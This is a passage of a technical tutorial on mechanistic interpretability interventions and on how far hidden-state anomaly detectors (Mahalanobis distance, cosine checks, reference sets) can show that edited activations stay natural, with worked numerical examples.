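# Checking interpretability interventions with hidden-state anomaly detectors

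## Interventions on hidden states and the assumption behind them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs in terms of its internal parts. Their main experimental tool is the intervention, in which they run the network on an input, change some of its internal values partway through, and compare the output with the unedited one. They use the difference to infer what the edited part does in ordinary operation. This inference is weaker if the edit puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own. One way to test for this is to use an anomaly detector, a statistical tool fitted to the network's normal internal values to flag unusual ones. It is less clear what to conclude when the detector flags nothing.

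### Hidden states

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, the network computes a list of $d$ numbers called the hidden state, or activation, $h_{\ell,p}$. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study, has 12 layers and $d = 768$. A ten-token prompt therefore gives 120 hidden states, each a point in 768-dimensional space.

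Each layer has two parts. As Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe them, attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") processes information within each position. Neither part replaces the state it received. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream:

$$h_{\ell+1,p} = h_{\ell,p} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

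All later layers read from this stream. According to *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models toward chosen values, this is why editing the stream changes what the model does. After the last layer, the network turns the state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Experimenters often record the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a competing one.

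### Patching, steering and ablation

The examples below use hidden states of two numbers instead of 768. The base state, which the intervention edits, is $h = (1, 1)$. The source state, which comes from a second prompt, is $s = (3, 2)$. The edited state is $\hat h$.

Patching replaces all or part of a hidden state with values from another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The first run processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the hidden states. The second processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the second run with one component's value copied from the clean run. If the third run gives "Paris" and the second did not, the component probably matters for the answer.

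- Patching the whole state gives $\hat h = s = (3, 2)$.
- Patching single coordinates sets $\hat h_i = s_i$ for the chosen $i$ and leaves the rest alone. Patching the first coordinate gives $(3, 1)$.
- Patching a subspace gives $\hat h = h + P(s - h)$, where $P$ projects onto the chosen directions. Take the single direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The difference $s - h = (2, 1)$ has length $0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 1 = 2$ along $u$, so $\hat h = (1, 1) + 2u = (2.2, 2.6)$.

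Steering adds a fixed direction, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the difference of means as a widely used way to find one. The researcher collects hidden states on prompts that show some trait and on prompts that don't, and subtracts the averages:

$$v = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}, \qquad \hat h = h + \alpha v$$

If the averages are $(4, 2)$ and $(1, 2)$, then $v = (3, 0)$. Strength $\alpha = 1$ moves the base state to $(4, 1)$, and $\alpha = 5$ moves it to $(16, 1)$. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) drew strengths from a range of 0.1 to 5 when patching along mean differences.

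Ablation removes a component's normal contribution $c(x)$ on input $x$. Zero ablation replaces it with $0$, mean ablation with the average $\mathbb{E}[c(x)]$ over some set of inputs, and resample ablation with $c(x')$ for another input $x'$. (These terms are used loosely. *What is activation patching?*, from the documentation of the software package graphpatch, reserves "patching" for values from other runs and "ablation" for constants, then uses the two words interchangeably.) Suppose a component writes 2 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half. Zero ablation writes 0 and mean ablation writes 4, neither of which the component ever produces. Resample ablation writes 2 or 6, which are both normal values for the component, but the value may be unusual given the network's other activations at that moment.

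*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to a model, with no reason to be neutral. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual intuition for preferring the mean. Every component writes to the common stream, so deleting even an irrelevant component's output can push later, relevant components off-distribution, into states unlike those they normally receive. The mean at least preserves whatever the component writes on every prompt, though the 2-or-6 component shows that this argument has limits.

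The last kind of edit uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, w_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, the $w_i$ are the dictionary directions, and the feature values $f_i(h)$ are zero or positive, most of them zero. Researchers often find that a feature tracks a recognisable concept. They run the network on $\hat h$ in place of $h$ to test how much the dictionary captures, and they change one $f_i$ before summing to edit one concept. With $b = 0$, directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and feature values 1.5 and 2, the reconstruction of $(3, 2)$ is $(2.7, 1.6)$. The two points are 0.5 apart, so replacing $h$ with its reconstruction changes the hidden state even when no feature value is edited.

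### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

Patching can also test a hypothesis about the algorithm inside a network. The researcher writes a simple program with named intermediate variables, guesses which part of the hidden state holds each variable, and swaps that part between two inputs. This swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the output the program predicts.

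The difficulty is guessing the right part, because a variable may lie along a mixture of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search to find it. The method learns a rotation $R$, swaps a block of the rotated coordinates and rotates back:

$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R\,h + D\,R\,s\big)$$

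$D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates in the block and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs after swaps match the program's, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Their worked example is a network with two hidden neurons that computes "A and B". It rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees and answers "true" if the two neurons sum to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden state $(-0.34, 0.94)$, and the source input (1, 1) gives $(0.60, 1.28)$. Replacing the base's A with the source's should change the answer from false to true. Replacing the first neuron's value gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays false. Undoing the rotation first turns the hidden states back into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and reapplying the rotation gives $(0.60, 1.28)$. This sums to 1.88, so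 the answer becomes true.

This network has only four possible inputs, so it has only four natural states. The neuron swap landed on none of them, and the rotated swap landed exactly on one. A rotated swap won't generally land on a natural state in other networks. If two variables go together in ordinary text, swapping one and keeping the other creates a combination that never occurs in the network's inputs, however good the rotation is.

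Interchange accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it depends only on outputs. On a task about whether two pairs of objects match, Geiger and colleagues' method reached an accuracy of 1.00 in its best setting, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. They also ran the search on random, untrained networks. It found nothing in small ones, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. In a wide enough hidden layer, a search can find ways to control the output that have little to do with anything the network learned.

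### The assumption that edited states are realistic

All of these methods assume that an edited state resembles states the network ordinarily reaches. Otherwise, it doesn't tell us about the network's ordinary computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption fundamental to causal interventions and notes that it often goes untested. Training shapes how a network responds to the states that training produces. Its response to other states is incidental, and may run through units that are inactive on every real input. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also lists off-distribution hidden states among the main risks of patching.

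One of several reasons to doubt the assumption is geometric. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Patching the first coordinate of the state $(r, 0)$ into the state $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at distance $r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41r$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates between enough pairs of states must produce a state outside the region they came from, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

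Another is the size of the edits. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply feature values by up to fifteen, citing the study by Lindsey and colleagues of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. Multiplying the second feature by fifteen in the autoencoder example above would take the state from $(2.7, 1.6)$ to $(19.5, 24)$, about ten times as far from the origin. To make the model give a synonym where the prompt asked for an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to apply six times the features' usual activation, which they call an "unnatural strength", and in another experiment they used ten times. They also inhibit features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values, although such features are never negative in ordinary operation. They attribute some of the high strengths to the features they found capturing only part of the mechanism. That may well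 be right, but it doesn't make the resulting states more ordinary.

An unrealistic edit also seems to have produced a wrong reading in an older case. Researchers used to corrupt prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, with three times the embeddings' standard deviation. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word, using GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". One attention head (each attention layer has several, working in parallel) helps by signalling that "John" has appeared twice. Under noise, the patching results made this head look harmful. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, presumably because the noise disrupted it. Zhang and Nanda called the evidence tentative and recommended word swaps.

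A whole state copied from another real prompt is natural by construction, but the neighbouring positions still hold states from the base prompt. The next attention layer mixes these states, so whether the edit is realistic depends on the combination, which a detector at the edited position doesn't measure.

An intervention needs more than realistic hidden states. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether a head that adds 0.5 to a logit difference would still add 0.5 after an earlier head changed. Patching one site at a time generally can't answer that, no matter how realistic the states are. On the one published circuit where they tested this directly, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Some unrealistic states are also harmless, because they differ from realistic ones in directions that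 have no effect on later layers.

### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector for hidden states has three parts. The reference set is a sample of natural states, recorded while the unedited network runs on chosen inputs. The scoring rule assigns a number to any state, with higher numbers meant to indicate stranger states. The threshold is the score above which the detector flags a state.

The software library in *reward-lens* (2026) has a simple one. It records a component's activations on ordinary inputs, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and scores a patched activation $a$ by its Mahalanobis distance:

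$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

This is the distance from the mean after rescaling each direction by its natural spread, so a step of 3 adds little to the distance where natural states vary by 10 and a lot where they vary by 0.1. By default, the detector flags any state with $D > 2$.

Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of natural states that it flags. The detection rate, or power, is the share of off-distribution states that it flags. Suppose a researcher has ten states and knows which are which:

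| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five natural states | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 |
| Five off-distribution states | 2.5, 5, 6, 7, 9 |

With the threshold at 4.5, the detector flags one natural state (the 8) and four off-distribution ones, so the false-alarm rate is 20% and the detection rate is 80%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 removes the false alarm, but the detector then catches only the 9, and the detection rate drops to 20%.

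AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random off-distribution state scores higher than a random natural one. Here, the 2.5 exceeds two natural scores, the 5, 6 and 7 exceed four each, and the 9 exceeds all five. The off-distribution state therefore scores higher in 19 of the $5 \times 5 = 25$ pairs, for an AUROC of $19/25 = 0.76$. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is backward. The AUROC is 0.76 at both thresholds, so it doesn't show what a particular check would have missed.

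In a real experiment, researchers don't have the labels in that table for an edited state. They see a score below the threshold and report that the intervention stayed within the natural distribution. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has a check of this kind for steering, patching and noising in Gemma 3. Edited states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the clean ones (1 means the same direction), and their lengths were 0.91 to 1.10 times the originals. The paper compares this with the natural variation between pairs of trials, where the middle 90% of cosines ran from 0.997 to 1.000 and the middle 90% of length ratios from 0.90 to 1.11. The edited lengths fall within the natural range, but the cosines may not, since a value of 0.992 would be above 0.99 and still below the natural range. The paper also includes a useful control, in which edits at the next token position drifted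 about as far but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. This counts against generic disruption as the cause. However, in a space of 768 dimensions, fixing cosine and length still leaves 766 dimensions in which the edited state could be unusual.

Passing a detector's check therefore doesn't show that a state is natural. A natural state is one that the unedited network produces on some input, so showing that a state is natural means finding an input that produces it, or at least comes close. Passing the check means only that one score, computed against one reference set, fell below one threshold. How strongly that suggests the state is natural depends on the detection rate. In the ten-state example with the threshold at 8.5, the detector never raises a false alarm, and nine states pass, four of which are off-distribution. For a state picked at random, passing the check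 lowers the chance of being off-distribution from 50% to 44%.

A low anomaly score can even be a sign that an edit worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen added units to pretrained models that stay inactive on every test prompt and activate only under intervention, so they knew which edits succeeded through a mechanism the model does not normally use. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they ranked the successful edits by distance to the nearest natural state, and by a related local measure. The AUROC for detecting the edits that used the wrong mechanism was between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four models. These edits tended to lie closer to natural states than the other successful edits, so a distance threshold would have been more likely to accept them.

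## Choosing the natural states to compare with

Whether an edited state counts as natural depends on which natural states the researcher compares it with, so the claim that an edit "stayed in distribution" has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies those states. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", takes the hidden state at the last token in some middle layer, and copies it into the run on "The Colosseum is in". The copied state is natural for that layer, since a real prompt produced it, and natural among states that lead to the answer "Paris". But the model never produces it at the last token of "The Colosseum is in" without the edit. If the researcher then adds a millionth to one coordinate, almost certainly no prompt produces the result exactly, although the change is far too small to matter.

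### Exactly reachable states

The most literal reference is the set of all states that the network can produce from a prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered states almost surely fall outside this set.

Their proof builds on a result about unedited states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, showed that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at their last tokens. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights that training starts from. For two fixed prompts $x$ and $x'$, consider the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

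$$g(\theta) = \lVert h(x;\theta) - h(x';\theta) \rVert^2$$

1. Every operation in a transformer with a smooth activation function, such as GELU, is real-analytic, meaning that near each point it equals its Taylor series. So $g$ is real-analytic too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. For example, $a^2 - b$ is zero only on a curve in the plane.
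3. It is possible to choose weights by hand that give the two prompts different states, so $g$ is not zero everywhere.
4. Random initial weights therefore miss the zero set with probability one, and so do the weights after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly, comparing about 5 billion pairs of states from 100,000 prompts, and found no two that coincided. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, either at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. It found a few at 4 bits, where the rounding is coarse enough to merge neighbouring states.

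Mishra and colleagues extend this to steering by taking $g$ to be the squared distance between a steered state $h + v$ and the natural state $h'$ of some other prompt, so $g(\theta, v) = \lVert h' - (h + v) \rVert^2$. At $v = 0$, this is the function from the injectivity proof, which is not identically zero. A randomly drawn $v$ therefore gives an exact match with probability zero.

Real steering vectors aren't random, since researchers compute them from the model's own states. But a difference of means is a finite sum of hidden states, so it is also a real-analytic function of the weights. The same argument then works if the steered and natural states differ for at least one setting of the weights. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings, assuming that each of the two prompt sets contains at least two prompts, that the prompts are not all the same length, and that no token position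 holds the same token throughout a set. Prompts in a chat template break the last assumption as written, because they all start with the same special tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, since the proof needs only one suitable setting of the weights.

One can also force a match by choosing $v = h' - h$. Their third theorem shows that if the same vector is added again at the next token, the steered state there almost surely differs from the state that follows $h'$ in the other prompt. A match at one token therefore doesn't turn the steered run into an ordinary run on some other text.

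They also tried to find matching prompts in three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It tries every vocabulary token in the first position until one reproduces the observed state, fixes that token, and moves on to the second position. It recovered the original prompts from unedited states in all three models, but failed at the first token for every prompt when the states were steered with a refusal vector or a persona vector.

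That failure is weak evidence of anything beyond the theorem. The state at the first token depends only on that token, so there are only as many natural states there as vocabulary entries, and a shift larger than the matching tolerance will nearly always miss all of them. Mishra and colleagues got a more informative result when they took the nearest token at each position anyway. This mostly recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the model gave its unsteered response to the recovered prompt. So the steered states looked like displaced versions of the original states, not like the states of some other prompt of the same length.

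Exact reachability is too strict a test for interventions, because almost every edit fails it. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ ten-token prompts, which can produce only finitely many states, and a finite set of points has zero volume in a continuous space. Allowing prompts of any length makes the set countably infinite, but its volume is still zero. An edit that shifts a state by one billionth therefore fails, just like one that multiplies a feature by fifteen. Even the unedited network can fail, because the same prompt can give slightly different rounding errors on different hardware.

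States are unreachable because tokens are discrete. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that standard transformers can produce essentially any state if their inputs can be arbitrary vectors instead of token embeddings. A typical sublayer computes $y = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN rescales its input to a roughly fixed length. Since $f$ only receives inputs of bounded size, it only adds a bounded amount. To reach a target $y$, we need an $x$ with $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, so such an $x$ exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A test for exact reachability would therefore accept essentially every edited state if inputs can be arbitrary vectors, but almost none if they must be real tokens.

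The obvious fix is to check whether a state lies within some tolerance of a reachable one, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. The tolerance would at least have to vary by layer. Among Nikolaou and colleagues' 100,000 prompts, the two closest states in Llama 3.1 8B were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. A tolerance of 0.1 would be a hundred times the smallest gap in the first layer but only about a sixth of the smallest gap in the last. Choosing a sensible tolerance requires knowing how natural states are spread out, which again depends on which natural states are used.

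### All states at the layer

The loosest workable reference is a sample of states from one layer, whatever text they came from. This is a marginal reference, because it ignores everything except the state itself. *reward-lens* uses this kind of reference and lets the user choose the prompts and responses.

A marginal reference can expose large departures, such as a state many times longer than any natural one. It can't expose a whole-state copy. Let $T(h)$ be any anomaly score that depends only on the state, and let $t$ be the threshold. If the source prompts come from the same distribution as the reference prompts, the copied state $s$ is just another draw from the natural states, so

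$$P(T(s) > t) = P(T(h) > t) = \text{false-alarm rate}.$$

Every marginal detector flags copied states exactly as often as natural ones, so its AUROC is 0.5 no matter how much data it has. If the source prompt is in the reference set, the distance from the copied state to its nearest natural neighbour is exactly zero.

This matters because researchers usually draw conclusions about the copied state in its new context, not about the state by itself. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining interpretability methods to non-experts, uses the Eiffel Tower example and infers from a changed output that the activation was sufficient for the behaviour "in the target context", but a marginal detector does not use that context.

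### States with the intended value

A class-conditional reference contains only natural states of the kind the edit is supposed to produce. Suppose a researcher edits the state for "The king from Paris said that" so that the model will continue with "she". If the edit is too weak, the state remains among the "he" states. It then easily passes a marginal check, but a check against only "she" states can flag it.

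Separating the classes also avoids a problem with averages. The component from earlier writes 2 or 6 but never their average, 4. A single Gaussian fitted to all its outputs has its mean at 4, so mean ablation gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero. With a separate reference for each value, the detector would flag 4 as unnatural.

There are two ways to decide which class an edited state belongs to. Liu and Chen use the model's output after the edit. If the model answers "she", they compare its downstream activity with natural runs that also answer "she". Grant and colleagues use the intended value. When they swap variables, they look for natural states from inputs where the variables have the values the swap was meant to produce. The two methods give different comparisons when an edit fails. If an edit meant to produce "she" leaves the model answering "he", the first method compares it with natural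 "he" runs, where it looks normal. A researcher who wants to know whether the edit set the variable correctly should therefore use the intended value.

The disadvantage is that matching states can be scarce. In one task with continuous-valued variables, Grant and colleagues found few natural examples with the right combination of values, so they generated a new token sequence for each intervention. This works well when the researcher can write an input that has the required values. If no such input exists, the researcher has already learned something about the intervention.

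Even with a class-conditional reference, a whole-state copy from a prompt with the intended answer will pass.

### States that fit the context

A context-conditional reference compares the edited state with natural states that occur alongside similar states at other positions and layers. The mismatch it is meant to catch already appears with two numbers. Suppose an early component writes $a$ and a later one responds with $b = 2a + 1$. On the base prompt, $a = 1$ and $b = 3$. On the source prompt, $a = 2$ and $b = 5$. There are three ways to copy from the source:

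- Copying only $a$ lets the later component recompute, which gives the pair $(2, 5)$.
- Copying only $b$ leaves $a$ at its old value, which gives $(1, 5)$.
- Copying both gives $(2, 5)$.

Each number in $(1, 5)$ is natural, but the pair never occurs because it violates $b = 2a + 1$. Kadu and colleagues describe the states that patching experiments reach in these terms. The experimenter chooses the value at the patched site, the model recomputes later sites, and earlier sites keep their values from the base prompt. They also analyze clamping, which here changes $a$ to 2 while holding $b$ at 3, giving the equally unnatural pair $(2, 3)$.

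The map from text to hidden states is almost surely injective, so each hidden state corresponds to only one possible text up to its position. After the Eiffel Tower copy, the state at "in" corresponds to "The Eiffel Tower is in", but the state one position earlier in the same layer corresponds to "The Colosseum is", so no prompt produces both states.

How much this matters seems to vary a lot. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models violate instructions to avoid a word, replaced the state at one position with its counterpart from a run without the instruction. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers could still get the instruction from other positions. In layer 27, the last one, the same replacement raised the probability by 0.38 in runs where the model had obeyed. A marginal detector would treat the copied states as natural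 in both cases, although after the early-layer replacements the network combined a state that lacked the instruction with others that contained it.

An older experiment is more reassuring. In *Look Before You Leap* (2023), each prompt had a context and a request about it, and the researchers copied a residual-stream state from one prompt (the source) into another (the base). When they did this in the middle layers, the models applied the source's request to the base's context and gave the corresponding answer over 80% of the normalised probability. This also worked between differently worded templates. The edited run behaves much like an ordinary run on a third prompt that has the base's context and the source's request. No prompt reproduces the edited run's combination of states exactly, but this third prompt may come close, so a researcher could run it and compare the two.

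However, a context-conditional reference can't hold everything fixed. The network is deterministic, so given the full text and all earlier layers, the unedited state is the only natural one at each point. Every edit that changes the state would then fail the check, just as with exact reachability. The researcher therefore has to decide which parts of the context to hold fixed.

A researcher could fix only the preceding tokens and compute the natural state for every token that could follow them, which gives about 128,000 states in Llama 3.1 8B. For the copied Eiffel Tower state, they would run "The Colosseum is" followed by each possible token and check whether any of the resulting states is close to the copied one. They could also fit a detector to pairs of states from neighbouring positions or layers, so that it can flag a pair like $(1, 5)$. This needs more data, because the detector has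 to learn how the two states vary together.

### Coordinate patches and boxes

Copying a whole state at least keeps the state itself natural. Patching only some coordinates generally doesn't, and Grant and colleagues prove exactly when patching this way can keep the state natural.

Let $M$ be a nonempty set of natural states in $d$ dimensions. Call $M$ patch-closed if replacing any choice of coordinates in one member of $M$ with those of another always gives a member of $M$. Let $I_i$ be the set of values that coordinate $i$ takes somewhere in $M$. The theorem is that

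$$M \text{ is patch-closed} \iff M = I_1 \times I_2 \times \dots \times I_d.$$

In other words, patching is safe for all pairs only if every combination of individually possible values occurs.

If $M$ contains every combination, then it is patch-closed, because a patch produces another combination. Conversely, suppose $M$ is patch-closed and take any combination $t = (t_1, \dots, t_d)$ with each $t_i$ in $I_i$. For each $i$, some member $m^{(i)}$ of $M$ has $t_i$ as its $i$-th coordinate. Starting from $m^{(1)}$, we patch in the second coordinate of $m^{(2)}$, then the third coordinate of $m^{(3)}$, and so on. Every step stays in $M$, and the last step gives $t$. Since $t$ was arbitrary, $M$ contains every combination.

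If $M$ is also convex, each $I_i$ is an interval, and their product is a box aligned with the axes. Any convex set that isn't such a box contains two states whose patch lies outside the set. For the disc in the previous section, both intervals are $[-r, r]$, so their product is a square that extends beyond the disc. The patched state $(r, r)$ is a corner of that square, at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre.

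The theorem guarantees that patching fails for some pair of states, but not that it fails for most pairs, or by much. For two states drawn uniformly from the disc, the patched state falls outside it with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} - 4/\pi^2$, or about 9.5%. In a 768-dimensional ball, patching half the coordinates puts the state outside the ball about 47% of the time, but typically by only one or two percent of the radius. Real hidden states don't fill a ball, so these figures are only illustrations.

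The theorem also explains the two-neuron "A and B" network from the previous section. After undoing the rotation, its four natural states are $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. These are all the combinations of 0 and 1, so swapping coordinates between them always gives a natural state. In the neurons' own coordinates, the four states don't form a product, so swaps can produce states outside the set. If the input with A false and B true never occurs, the variables depend on each other, and choosing better axes doesn't make the set a product. Even after undoing the rotation, patching the first coordinate of $(0,0)$ into $(1,1)$ creates the missing state $(0,1)$.

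If a detector checks that each neuron stays within its natural range, the states it accepts form a box. By the theorem, a coordinate patch between two states in the box stays in the box, so the detector can never flag such a patch. Liu and Chen built a similar difficulty into some of their planted pathways, which spread their effect over 128 neurons and clipped each one to its natural range, so that only the combination of values was unusual.

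### Building the reference set

The choice of text matters for every reference above. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia, two general text collections and Python code. In an experiment on pronouns, a detector that uses such a broad reference will accept states that only occur in code, while one that uses a reference built from the experiment's own sentence template will flag states that are ordinary elsewhere. Reporting results for both is probably best. Random strings of tokens are also prompts, and SipIt can recover them from their states, but few researchers would want them in a reference for ordinary language.

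Each layer needs its own reference. Von Strauss found that raw distances between states tend to grow with depth because the state vectors get longer, but that distances rescaled by a typical vector length for the layer stay roughly stable.

Token position also matters. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* compares edited states with natural variation at the same positions across 3,000 trials. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses hidden states to predict when a system prompt brings back a behaviour learned in fine-tuning. It records them at the last prompt token because that position has access to the whole prompt but not to the response.

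In many transformers, the first token's state is far larger than the others, so pooling it with them can hide an unusual edit. Suppose that in one coordinate, nine states out of ten lie near 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth, from the first token, is 1,000. The pooled mean is 100 and the pooled standard deviation is about 300. An edited state at 50 is then 50 standard deviations from the mean of the ordinary tokens, measured by their own spread, but only 0.17 pooled standard deviations from the pooled mean. Leaving out first tokens, or giving them their own reference, avoids the problem.

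Reference texts should also be about as long as the experimental ones, because length can shift detector scores. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, distances between states rise quickly as short prompts get longer and then level off.

The number of prompts can overstate the number of distinct states. Liu and Chen's pronoun task combines 20 noun pairs with 20 locations and 12 verbs, for up to 4,800 prompts of each gender. But a state depends only on the text up to its position. In prompts like "The king from Paris said that", the state at "king" is the same whatever location and verb follow, so there are only about 20 distinct states of each gender at the noun.

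For the same reason, a researcher who sets some natural states aside to calibrate the threshold should split them by prompt and keep prompts with the same opening on the same side of the split. Otherwise, some held-out states may be exact duplicates of states in the reference set, and their anomaly scores will be too low. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* takes a related precaution by measuring hidden states and behaviour on separate sets of questions.

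## Fitting a detector to hidden states, and what detectors have found

Researchers can fit any of several detectors to a reference set. Each measures a different kind of departure from the set, so an edited state can pass one detector and fail another. In the formulas below, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the reference states and $\mu$ is their mean. As before, an edit turns $h$ into $\hat h$.

### Cosine and norm ratio

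The cheapest check compares the edited state with the original by direction and by length:

$$\cos(h, \hat h) = \frac{h \cdot \hat h}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert \hat h \rVert}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert \hat h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Fitting only requires computing the same two numbers for pairs of natural states, which gives a normal range. In the study of verbal confidence in Gemma 3 described earlier, the cosines were within this range at steering strength 2 but outside it at strength 5. There they were 0.992 to 0.995, below the 5th percentile for natural pairs (0.997 or 0.998, depending on the position). *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* nevertheless reports that all the shifts stayed within natural variability.

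A bigger problem is that both numbers mostly measure the size of the edit. At strength 5, the steering vector was 15% as long as the state. If its cosine with the state was about 0.63, the squared length after steering would be $1 + 2(0.15)(0.63) + 0.15^2 \approx 1.21$ times the original. That gives a norm ratio of 1.10 and a cosine of 0.994 between the original and steered states, which match one of the strength-5 rows.

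Mean ablation also passes the check easily. Replacing a state with the average over 100 trials gave a cosine of 0.999 and a norm ratio of 0.995 or more. Yet the paper warns that averaging high- and low-confidence states does not produce a medium-confidence state. Cosines this high are common when all states share a large component. For example, the states $(100, 5)$ and $(100, -5)$ have a cosine of 0.995, but they point in opposite directions after their mean, $(100, 0)$, is subtracted. Centring the states first therefore makes the cosine much more informative.

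### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance is easiest to understand along the principal directions of the reference set. These are perpendicular axes $q_1, \dots, q_d$, ordered by how much the states vary along them, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds them. If the variance along $q_i$ is $\lambda_i$, then

$$D(\hat h)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\big(q_i \cdot (\hat h - \mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

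Dividing by $\lambda_i$ is useful because an edit can be small overall and still move a state somewhere no natural state lies. But the division also makes the distance depend heavily on the smallest variances, and estimates of these from limited data are too small.

With $n \le d$ reference states, the estimated variance is exactly zero in some directions and the distance is undefined. For Llama 3.1 8B, where $d = 4096$, a researcher needs at least 4,097 states. Slightly more than the minimum is still too few. Suppose natural states are Gaussian with $d = 768$, and a researcher fits the detector to 1,000 of them. Those states have an average $D^2$ of 767, but new natural states average about 3,340. If the researcher sets the threshold using the same 1,000 states, the detector will flag practically every new natural state.

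The usual fix is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance toward a simpler matrix. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, add a small constant $c$ to every variance:

$$D_c(\hat h)^2 = (\hat h - \mu)^\top (\hat\Sigma + cI)^{-1} (\hat h - \mu)$$

This makes the distance stable but less sensitive in the directions where it was most sensitive before. If natural states have a variance of 0.01 along some direction, a step of 1 in that direction is 10 standard deviations. With $c = 1$, the same step adds about 1 to the rescaled distance.

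Another fix is to keep only the top $k$ principal directions. *TrajGuard* (2026), which catches jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) while the model is writing, combines the two fixes by applying shrinkage within a PCA subspace. With $d = 4096$ and $k = 100$, however, an edit can move the state any distance along the 3,996 dropped directions without changing its score.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared the full distance with the PCA version on a Mistral model that it had fine-tuned to answer questions in two different ways. The full distance separated the two ways of answering better, with an average AUROC of 0.871 against 0.796 for the PCA version. A researcher who needs PCA can still catch changes in the directions it discards by also scoring that part of the state, $\lVert (I - QQ^\top)(\hat h - \mu) \rVert$, where the columns of $Q$ are the directions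 kept.

Either way, checking one state takes only about $d^2$ multiplications, or 17 million for $d = 4096$, compared with billions for a forward pass of the model. The method's main limitation is that it describes natural states as a single ellipsoid, so it misses curves and gaps inside the ellipsoid, like the gap between 2 and 6 in the earlier example.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about overall shape. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026), a paper on interventions in models that process both images and text, stores a bank of natural states and scores a new state by its average distance to the $k$ closest, $N_k(\hat h)$:

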